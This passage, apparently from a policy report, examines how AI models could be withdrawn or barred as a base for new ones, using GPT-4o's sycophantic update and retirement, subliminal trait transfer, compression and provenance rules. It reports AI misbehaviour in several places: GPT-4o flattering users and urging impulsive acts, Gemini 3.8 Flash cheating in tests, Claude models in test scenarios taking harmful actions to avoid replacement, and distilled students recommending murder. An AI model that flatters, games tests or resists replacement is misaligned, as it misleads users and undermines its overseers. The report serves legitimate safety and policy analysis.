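The three-year figure is an assumption, and phone lifetimes vary. Some people replace a phone every year and others keep one for a decade, so a dwindling number of phones with A5/2 would probably stay in use well beyond three years after the ban.

The decline also starts only when manufacturers stop selling phones with the cipher. 3GPP did not extend the ban to older releases until September 2007, and a phone sold with A5/2 in the summer of 2007 had a 37% chance of still being in use three years later, on the same assumptions. Nobody had to give up a working phone, but owners of old ones stayed exposed to the attack until they replaced them.

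### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024, shows that a developer can withdraw a served model quickly, but that withdrawal can take a long time once people depend on the model.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

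OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

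The April rollback was about as easy as a withdrawal can be. OpenAI had a better version ready, it accepted that the update was defective, and hardly anyone could have come to rely on a version only a few days old.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Nairametrics (2026) reported that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them of ample notice before any future retirement. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

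That announcement came on 29 January 2026, and GPT-4o left ChatGPT fifteen days later, on 13 February, which was arguably not ample notice. OpenAI said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason. Paying customers objected again on social media. One, quoted by Nairametrics, complained that OpenAI had already restricted GPT-4o so heavily that it flagged conversations about Airbnb.

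Even then, GPT-4o remained available outside ChatGPT. Other companies' software could use it through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), and Microsoft offered it on its own cloud service. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and, for Microsoft, from *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* by the tracking service Intertwinesys.

| Date | Where GPT-4o ended |
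|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT, for most users |
| 17 February 2026 | API: the version tuned for ChatGPT |
| 31 March 2026 | Microsoft's cloud: standard deployments |
| 3 April 2026 | Customised chatbots of business and education customers |
| 1 October 2026 | Microsoft's cloud: other deployments |
| 23 October 2026 | API: the snapshot of May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | API: the snapshots of August and November 2024 |

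OpenAI could restore an older version for everyone in about a day, but it is taking eleven months to retire GPT-4o. A rule requiring a developer to "withdraw" a variant would have to specify the exact version and which of these services it covered. The three API snapshots are all older than the sycophantic update, so a finding about that update would not automatically apply to them.

### Notice periods and pinned versions

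Developers already retire models regularly because old ones are expensive to keep available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's name. A retirement rule for served models would therefore often only bring forward a retirement that was going to happen anyway. A phone manufacturer, by contrast, saved almost nothing by removing an old cipher, which may be why GEA-1 stayed in phones for so long.

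The three largest American developers give their customers different amounts of warning.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Two weeks for previews |
| A recent case | Last GPT-4o snapshots: three months | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash: 29 days |
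| Requests after that date | Fail, unless OpenAI has agreed to provide dedicated capacity | Fail | Often go to a newer model |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice if "safety or compliance concerns" require it, so its notice periods would not prevent it from obeying a retirement rule. It gave customers only three months' notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots, half its normal minimum. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not explain why, so customers can't tell whether it was relying on the safety exception. A standard could usefully require developers to give a reason, because companies that host the same model or have built on it need to know if the model has a defect.

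Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 but only its 60-day minimum for Claude Opus 4.5, according to its *Model deprecations*. A rule that allowed six months for withdrawal would fit all three companies' usual schedules.

Google gives the least warning. A reply in the developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* promised at least two weeks' notice for preview models, but Google had announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview only 11 days in advance. Google Cloud sets a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and stops accepting new users of the model a month before that date.

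Customers can often choose between a fixed version of a model and a general name that always points to the latest version. Choosing the fixed version, known as pinning, keeps a product's behaviour consistent, but it also preserves any defects until the developer retires that version. Customers who use the general name receive both improvements and new faults automatically. A retirement rule would therefore mainly affect customers who pin.

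Google has blurred this distinction by redirecting requests for retired models. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it was now sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since 1 December it has also sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices.

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that redirecting requests to a newer model is worse for customers than shutting the old one down. When a model is shut down, software that depends on it fails immediately and its owner notices. Redirected requests may keep working with a different model at a different price, or fail only when they use a setting the new model rejects.

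Redirection does make a ban easier to enforce, though. A phone app may have a retired model's name written into it and keep requesting that model until the user installs an update. Google can answer those requests with a newer model, whereas 3GPP could not replace a cipher in a phone somebody already owned. But the newer model needs to be safer. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be no better, but automatic redirection delivers a successor's defects to users as quickly as its improvements.

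Google has also imposed a restriction similar to the ban on A5/2 in new phones. In September 2026 it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, in order to save computing capacity. It said it would serve those customers "until further notice", and about six weeks later it gave notice for two of the models. A standards body that adopted a similar rule would need to set an end date, because phones eventually wear out but a program can keep sending requests to the same model for as long as it is available.

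### Hosted copies

When a developer sells its models through another company's cloud, the host may decide when to retire them. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to its own API and to some cloud services, including Microsoft Foundry. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages. A model that Anthropic has withdrawn can therefore still be on sale elsewhere under the same name.

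A host can also retire a model before its developer does. Microsoft was due to retire its last GPT-4o deployments in October 2026, three months before OpenAI was due to retire the model from its own API. Microsoft's standard deployments ended six months before its last ones, and it began automatically upgrading customers to a newer model three weeks before the standard deployments ended.

These overlapping schedules can confuse customers. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, posted on Microsoft's support forum the day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Patel (2026) asked whether the same retirement applied to Azure Foundry, wanting an answer before a live product stopped working.

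A retirement rule that bound only developers would leave hosts to decide what to do with these copies, much as 3GPP's ban left operators to decide what to do with their base stations. But there are only a few large hosts, and each can withdraw a model centrally, so extending the rule to them should be much easier than persuading hundreds of operators.

### Downloaded copies

Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back the sycophantic update to GPT-4o if it had been an open-weight model. OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but everyone who had downloaded the faulty one would have decided for themselves whether to replace it.

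The developer can remove a model's files from its own website and ask sites that share models to do the same. This would resemble the ban on A5/2 in new phones, but phones eventually break, while people can keep making perfect copies of a file. Even if the European Commission requested a recall, the developer could not remove files from computers it has no access to.

Most people will probably abandon an old open-weight model anyway when a better one appears, but some may keep a deficient variant because it does things that newer ones refuse to do. This problem did not arise with A5/2. Owners of old phones did not keep them for the sake of the cipher, so the number of phones with it fell regardless of what anyone thought of it.

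If 5% of users kept a model permanently and the rest gave it up at the same rate as in the phone calculation, about 7% would still be using it after twelve years, compared with 2% for the phones. Roughly three-quarters of those remaining would be permanent users. These figures are invented, but any group that never switches will make up a growing share of the remaining users. If that group includes people who want the model for harmful purposes, the danger will fall much more slowly than the number of users.

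For open-weight models, then, the decision to release matters far more than any later rule. A standards body could ask for stricter tests before release than it does for served models. Developers of open models could fairly object that this puts them at a disadvantage, but they cannot correct a mistake after release, as developers of served models can.

### People who want the old model

Phone users gained nothing from A5/2, so GSMA could argue that even falling back to no encryption was better. But an AI model variant with a defect can also be the one that people like best or that works best for them.

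The case for a ban also depends on who the defect harms. A flattering chatbot mainly harms the person who enjoys talking to it, while a model that helps with cyberattacks harms people who have never used it. The case is strongest for cyberattacks, because the victims have no say in which model the attacker uses. Banning a flattering model overrules adults about something they chose, so it needs better evidence of serious harm.

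VentureBeat reported that Terre, a critic of GPT-4o, saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem. Terre argued that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. This may be true of some users, but people also campaign to keep discontinued products that have done them no harm. The argument also leaves satisfied users no way to defend a model, because it treats their satisfaction as evidence against the model.

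In April 2025, users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic model update liked it, and OpenAI gave their approval too much weight. This suggests that popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe, though it isn't evidence that the model is harmful either.

Businesses have reason to object to a model's retirement because they build software around it, and the replacement may need different settings or give worse results. Nick_D (2026), in *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash*, wrote that a newer Google model did worse on their company's internal tests even after staff had rewritten their instructions for it. Another developer reported the same problem with a different successor. Neither published the tests, but they have no obvious reason to prefer an old model that works less well. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash less than five months after Nick_D's appeal.

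The end of GPT-4o causes similar trouble. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, which costs less for the same amount of text. But Digital Matters warns that, by default, the new model reasons before it answers, which can increase the total cost, slow replies and break older software. Many small websites may be using GPT-4o through a plug-in that nobody has looked at since 2024. Companies that paid to fine-tune GPT-4o will lose their versions the day the model is withdrawn, eight days after OpenAI closes self-service fine-tuning to existing customers.

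When a model disappears, researchers also can't repeat experiments on it or compare it with its successors, and they may need a defective model to find out what caused the defect. Anthropic lists this loss to research among the drawbacks of retirement. It also mentions a risk that ciphers don't pose, since some Claude models in fictional test scenarios took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Its most speculative concern is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired.

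Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the new commitments go beyond anything seen at other AI labs. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chatbot can still choose the model, and others can request access through the API. Anthropic has not promised to keep other retired models available in this way.

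These objections justify a reasonable notice period and continued access for researchers, but not an indefinite delay. A model with a serious defect is just as dangerous to other people when its customers find it hard to replace. Access on request, as Anthropic offers for Opus 3, would suit researchers who study a defective model. Keeping the model available to every paying customer would largely defeat the purpose of retiring it.

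A rule could also withdraw a model from only some uses. Flattery matters when people ask a chatbot for advice about their lives, but hardly at all when a program uses the same model to sort invoices. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT long before the API, though it did not present this as a safety measure. A standards body could use the same order for a defect that mainly affects conversation. A defect that lets outsiders take control of an agent would call for withdrawal from the API first, since business software often gives a model access to email, files and payments.

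### Models used only inside their developer

All these rules assume that a developer offers its model to somebody. But developers also use models they have never released, and some staff want this to become normal for the most powerful ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates in and around the two companies, and reported that many employees no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. The employees disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

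An unreleased AI model can cause harm outside the company that made it, whereas A5/2 handsets kept in a phone maker's laboratory would not have endangered anyone else's calls. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility also covers how it uses models itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

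A ban on offering models with known safety defects might increase their internal use. A developer that had to withdraw a capable model from sale would still have the weights and the computers to run it, and could use it for its own software or research. Customers would be safer, but inside the company the model might have more access to sensitive systems than it had when customers used it.

To prevent this, a rule would have to apply to running a model as well as selling it. The FRONTIER Act would give the US government power over internal use, but only to prevent an imminent disaster. If the defect were less dangerous, such as frequent cheating, the developer would still decide whether to keep running the model.

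## Rules against building on a deficient model

Withdrawing a deficient model may not remove its defect from the market, because other companies may already have built products from the model. Harvey, an American legal technology company, made its first in-house model in 2026 by training Moonshot's Kimi K3 further on legal data, according to iFeng's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). The Saudi company Humain similarly trained MiniMax-M3, another Chinese open-weight model, on Arabic text, as Liu (2026) reported in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*.

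Manufacturers implemented A5/2 without changing it, so 3GPP did not have to consider ciphers derived from it. An AI standards body would have to decide whether to forbid companies from building new models on a deficient model, as well as from offering the deficient model itself. That decision depends on how companies build new models from old ones and whether the defect carries over.

### Four ways to build on a model

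A company can build on a model by fine-tuning it, compressing it, or merging its weights with those of other models, for example by averaging them. All three methods start from the original model's weights, so a standard could list the weight files of deficient models and forbid anyone to use them.

Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing model's outputs, without necessarily reusing any of its weights. Any customer can collect those outputs, so a ban on building on a deficient model would have to cover its outputs as well as its weights.

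### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best-known evidence that distillation can pass on a defect comes from a study by Alex Cloud and colleagues, released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed GPT-4.1 to prefer owls, for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to the preference and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. This student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The researchers called this effect subliminal learning and also found it when the teacher wrote computer code.

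The researchers also used a misaligned teacher model, which tended to give harmful answers. Its student became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data. When a user complained about their husband, the student recommended murdering him, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights it shares with the student. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights alter the outputs on the training text. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, one small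 training step changes its weights by

s ≈ η JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is then

d · s ≈ η |Jd|²

which cannot be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student moves in the teacher's direction or stays where it is. The argument fails for two models that started from different weights. It also covers only one small step, so it does not predict how strong a trait will become after full training.

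The original traits were simple, and outsiders can no longer repeat the main experiment because OpenAI has closed the fine-tuning service it used. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore tried three smaller open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The most striking result came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But a few animals became less popular after training that should have promoted them, and Ministral 8B, a French model, showed almost no effect.

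A simple classifier trained to tell numbers generated by one teacher model with the trait from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer that inspected such data would probably find nothing to remove.

### How far the effect reaches

Two groups disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This form of fine-tuning uses little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, subliminal learning was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

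Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that the smallest passed on the teacher's traits most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. The effect grew with more data and with penalties that hold a model close to its starting point, although such penalties might have been expected to protect it.

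The effect is still a concern even if it is an artefact of LoRA, because LoRA is a standard way to adapt a model cheaply. Small companies are therefore likely to use the method that passes on traits most readily.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy on the numbers each one generated, another on that copy's numbers, and so on. The first models mentioned owls in every answer. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

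When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still leaned in the original teachers' direction. Adding that internal difference to an untreated copy made it mention owls in about a fifth of its answers. A model could therefore pass an ordinary test while still carrying an inherited trait. The researchers could measure the trait internally only because they had the original teachers, which a company testing somebody else's model would usually lack. They also studied only one harmless preference in one model, and they chose two of the three family lines because the teachers in those lines produced plenty of usable data.

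Students can also inherit a trait slightly different from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) taught teachers to favour particular colours and found that students often came to favour related ones. A standards body that tested descendants only for the parent's exact defect could miss a related one.

Transfer does not strictly require a shared base either. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and the trait can reach unrelated models more easily. Follow-up work attributes this to faint traces of the trait in the text, which careful readers can often spot. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) looked for the effect in training data for AI agents and found that, despite the filtering, students scored worse than the original model on most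 safety benchmarks. But all the students declined similarly, so the fine-tuning itself may account for some of the drop.

These experiments give reason for concern that a new model may inherit traits from its parent when the two share a base model. But they mostly involve simple preferences, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a habit such as Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating would pass to a new model.

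### What compression and fine-tuning change

Compression usually weakens a model's safety, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites cases in which it preserved or strengthened refusals. The refusal rates below come from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which tested models on 320 harmful requests. The study compressed the working memory a model uses while it runs, not the weights, so the figures are only a rough guide to copies with compressed weights. Fewer bits mean heavier compression.

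| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Moderate compression barely changed the refusal totals, even though some individual responses changed. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by only about two percentage points, but the model complied with about 23 of the 114 requests it had previously refused (20.2%) and refused about 16 that it had previously answered. A company that compared only the two refusal rates would miss most of these changes.

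Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. In *Q-realign* (2026), it made several chat models more harmful, some much more than others. Repairing the models while compressing them produced the lowest harmful scores of any method compared, averaging 7.64% in the main experiment, with little loss of accuracy on the models' intended tasks.

A ban based only on a model's ancestry would forbid a derivative even if its parent's defects had been repaired. It would also allow a derivative that is worse than its parent, as long as nobody considered the parent deficient.

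### Who answers for a derivative

Under the AI Act, most duties concerning a general-purpose model fall on its "provider". In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2025) said that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

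Very few derivatives come near this. Harvey trained its model for two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. Suppose that each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training used 40% of that capacity. The total is then

150 × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, and that model has systemic risk, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. On these assumptions, Harvey used less than a quarter of that.

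Humain's case requires no assumption about chips, because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Humain kept the number of parameters the same and trained on a little over a trillion tokens. It would have crossed the threshold only if MiniMax had trained the original model on no more than about three trillion. One of the Commission's examples, a model with just 600 million parameters, was trained on 36 trillion.

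Composer 2, a model from the American coding company Cursor, is a rare exception. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports an employee's statement that only about a quarter of the computation behind the model came from its base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor would then have used about three times as much computation as went into the base, or about nine times the threshold.

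The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the computation threshold and expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. In its *General FAQ*, it presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation. Limiting paperwork is a reasonable aim, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. Van der Weijden and colleagues altered Qwen's political answers by training it on 10,000 short lists of numbers, a negligible amount of training.

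The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission promises to assess cases individually, so it could perhaps treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. If it does not, the original developer remains the only provider, although it may not know about the derivative or be able to withdraw it. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick suggests that developers write their licences so that anyone who releases a modified model under a new name becomes the provider of that model.

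The Commission's method of counting computation also favours distillation. When assessing whether a model poses a systemic risk, a company that merged other models to make it must count the computation behind all the combined weights, while a company that distilled it from a parent need not count the parent's training. The distilling company must still count the computation used to generate any private training data. A rule against building on deficient models could not rely on these categories and would have to apply to anyone who makes a derivative, however little computation they use.

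### Records of ancestry

Nobody can obey or enforce such a rule without knowing what a model was built on. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, and the connection became public only after outsiders found references to it. Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor's access, through a hosting company, was part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

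Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) describes similar cases elsewhere. Rakuten presented Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance model, and within hours developers found DeepSeek's name in its configuration file. Humain's model was described as "100% Saudi" until readers noticed that its dimensions matched MiniMax-M3's.

Licences differ in whether people must disclose which model they built on. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, requires people to keep the copyright notice but doesn't require them to advertise a model's origin. Moonshot added a condition for Kimi K2.5 that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name prominently. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 goes furthest, requiring anyone who distributes a model built from Llama, or trained on its outputs, to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

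Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, has an optional field in which publishers can name a base model and state whether theirs is a fine-tuned, merged or compressed version of it. A standard could make this field compulsory and also require publishers to name any models whose outputs were used as training data. Cloud and colleagues similarly argued that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their data come from.

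Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, would be the hardest part to record accurately. American developers accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models this way, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. A company that had used a rival's outputs without permission would be unlikely to list them. Developers also collect AI-generated text from the web without knowing which model wrote it. A workable rule would cover only outputs that a company deliberately generates or buys for training.

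EU law makes it easier for a developer to require attribution than to forbid others from building on a model. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a model's licence must let anyone modify it freely, but the licence may require attribution. A developer that added a clause against building on a deficient variant would lose the exemptions. Models with systemic risk are ineligible for the exemptions, so their developers would not face this loss. A new clause also would not bind people who had already downloaded the model under the old licence.

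### The parallel with the shared key

A5/2 endangered calls encrypted with stronger ciphers because a phone used the same key with every cipher. A deficient AI model is mainly a danger to models built from it, which may start with its weights or learn from its answers. It does not weaken a better model simply by running beside it.

A sibling is at risk if a developer uses the deficient model to produce the sibling's training data. This could easily happen within one company, where several variants often share a base. Cloud and colleagues warned that data from a misaligned model could affect later versions even after careful filtering. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed their study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he considered such accidents more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

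Removing A5/2 from a phone immediately protected the phone's other ciphers from attacks through it, but withdrawing a parent model does not protect the models already built from it. A ban on building from a deficient model would protect only future models, and existing ones would need testing.

Every phone with A5/2 was also vulnerable, whereas a model derived from a deficient one may not inherit the defect. Ministral, for example, barely picked up its teacher's preferences. The technical repairs for GSM depended on both phones and networks, but the maker of a derivative can usually retrain it without anyone else's help, so repair is a more realistic alternative to a ban than it was for GSM.

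### When to ban and when to repair

The case for a ban is strongest when a developer wants to distil a misaligned model into another with the same base. Filtering the training data may not remove the problem, and tests of the student's behaviour may not reveal it. The developer can often use a different teacher, so the ban would restrict it fairly little. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some hope of a repair, since removing one pattern of internal activity almost eliminated a student's inherited trait, but someone has to find the pattern first. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which demonstrated subliminal learning on seven new tasks, is an early attempt to find inherited traits without knowing in advance what they are.

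Repair is better for defects that are easy to measure, such as a tendency to obey an attacker's hidden instructions. A company that fine-tunes DeepSeek's R1-0528 might reduce that weakness, much as Perplexity removed the political refusals from R1. A complete ban on building on deficient models would prevent such repairs. It could also stop the original developer from correcting its own model, because the simplest correction is often more training on the same weights.

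A standard could therefore presume that any fine-tuned, merged or compressed version has its parent model's defect until its maker shows otherwise on the same test. Under the hypothetical 5% limit for cheating, the maker of a derivative that cheated as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra would need about 110 independent runs to show that it meets the limit. A company like Harvey could afford those runs, though a hobbyist who publishes compressed copies of other people's models might not. The original developer could test the common compressed versions once for everybody.

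## How anyone could check that a withdrawn model is gone

The Bochum researchers found GEA-1 in phones after its ban by running their own tests on the phones, which required no help or permission from a manufacturer.

A customer of a cloud service sees only a model's answers, so they can't check that a withdrawn model is gone. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that these customers have no guarantee that the intended model produced a response. The model's name isn't proof either, because a provider can redirect requests to another model, as Google does openly with some retired models.

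A retirement rule would first have to define "gone". Nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists anywhere, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models. A more realistic rule would require the provider to stop offering the withdrawn model to customers, under its own name or any other. Anyone can send a request to the old name and see whether it fails. Checking whether the model is still running under a different name is much harder.

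### Comparing answers with a reference copy

One way to check is to compare a service's answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test.

1. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to the reference copy. Repetition is necessary because a model picks its words partly at random and rarely gives the same answer twice. Gao and colleagues typically used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, or 250 answers per side.

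2. The tester computes a distance between the two sets of answers. The most effective measure in the study counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Let a be the average count for two reference answers, b the average for two answers from the service, and c the average for one of each. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the distance is D = a + b − 2c.

3. The tester decides whether D is larger than chance would produce. One way is to mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and compute D again, many times over. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the two models differ.

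Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If mixed pairs also match at 12 positions on average, D is 0 and shows no sign of a difference. If they match at only 9, D is 6.

In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median success rate of 77.4%. It did better at telling two separate models apart, except for some closely related models in Meta's Llama family, which it distinguished about three-quarters of the time.

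Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of them found differences from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's versions of all four models differed, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

These differences do not prove that anyone cheated. A host may compress a model to save money or set it up incorrectly, and customers may never notice. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test although it had disclosed compression, so the test may have missed a small change. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the research before publication.

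### Later tests and their error rates

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. When they repeated the test on compressed models, it detected fewer than 20% of cases among the smaller ones. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style was also no better than guessing at telling compressed models from the originals, with an accuracy of about 50%. Asking a model what it was did not help much, because it usually gave only its family name and developer.

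Outputs also differ between honest services running the same model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness turned off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A test that treated every difference as a substitution would therefore flag nearly every service, including honest ones.

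Researchers have since tried to allow for this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced another test and tried it on compressed, fine-tuned and completely replaced models. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted this test and Gao's and set both to tolerate the ordinary variation among honest services. It reports that neither then detected the substitution when another model supplied a tenth of 200 answers.

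TokenRhythm's own method measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. For each token, let s be the actual surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token), H the surprise the model would expect on average, and σ² its variance. The score for a whole answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The method first adjusts for the service's overall level of randomness, then counts the answers that score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a genuine model would produce about one such answer in 740, so a set of 200 answers would usually contain none. In practice, the researchers set the threshold by running the claimed model under many legitimate settings.

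They tested 26 services they considered honest, which offered models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test setting. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

One of the failures, directly relevant to a retirement rule, came when the researchers tried to detect Qwen3.6-27B, an older release, among answers supposedly from its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. With ordinary user settings, they caught a 10% substitution 69% of the time when another company ran the older model. When the answers came from the developer's own platform, they never caught it, even with twice as many requests. When the older model supplied a quarter of the answers, they still detected it only 7% of the time.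 The older model was the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how each company ran it. The researchers tested no share above a quarter, so their results don't show how well the method would detect a complete replacement.

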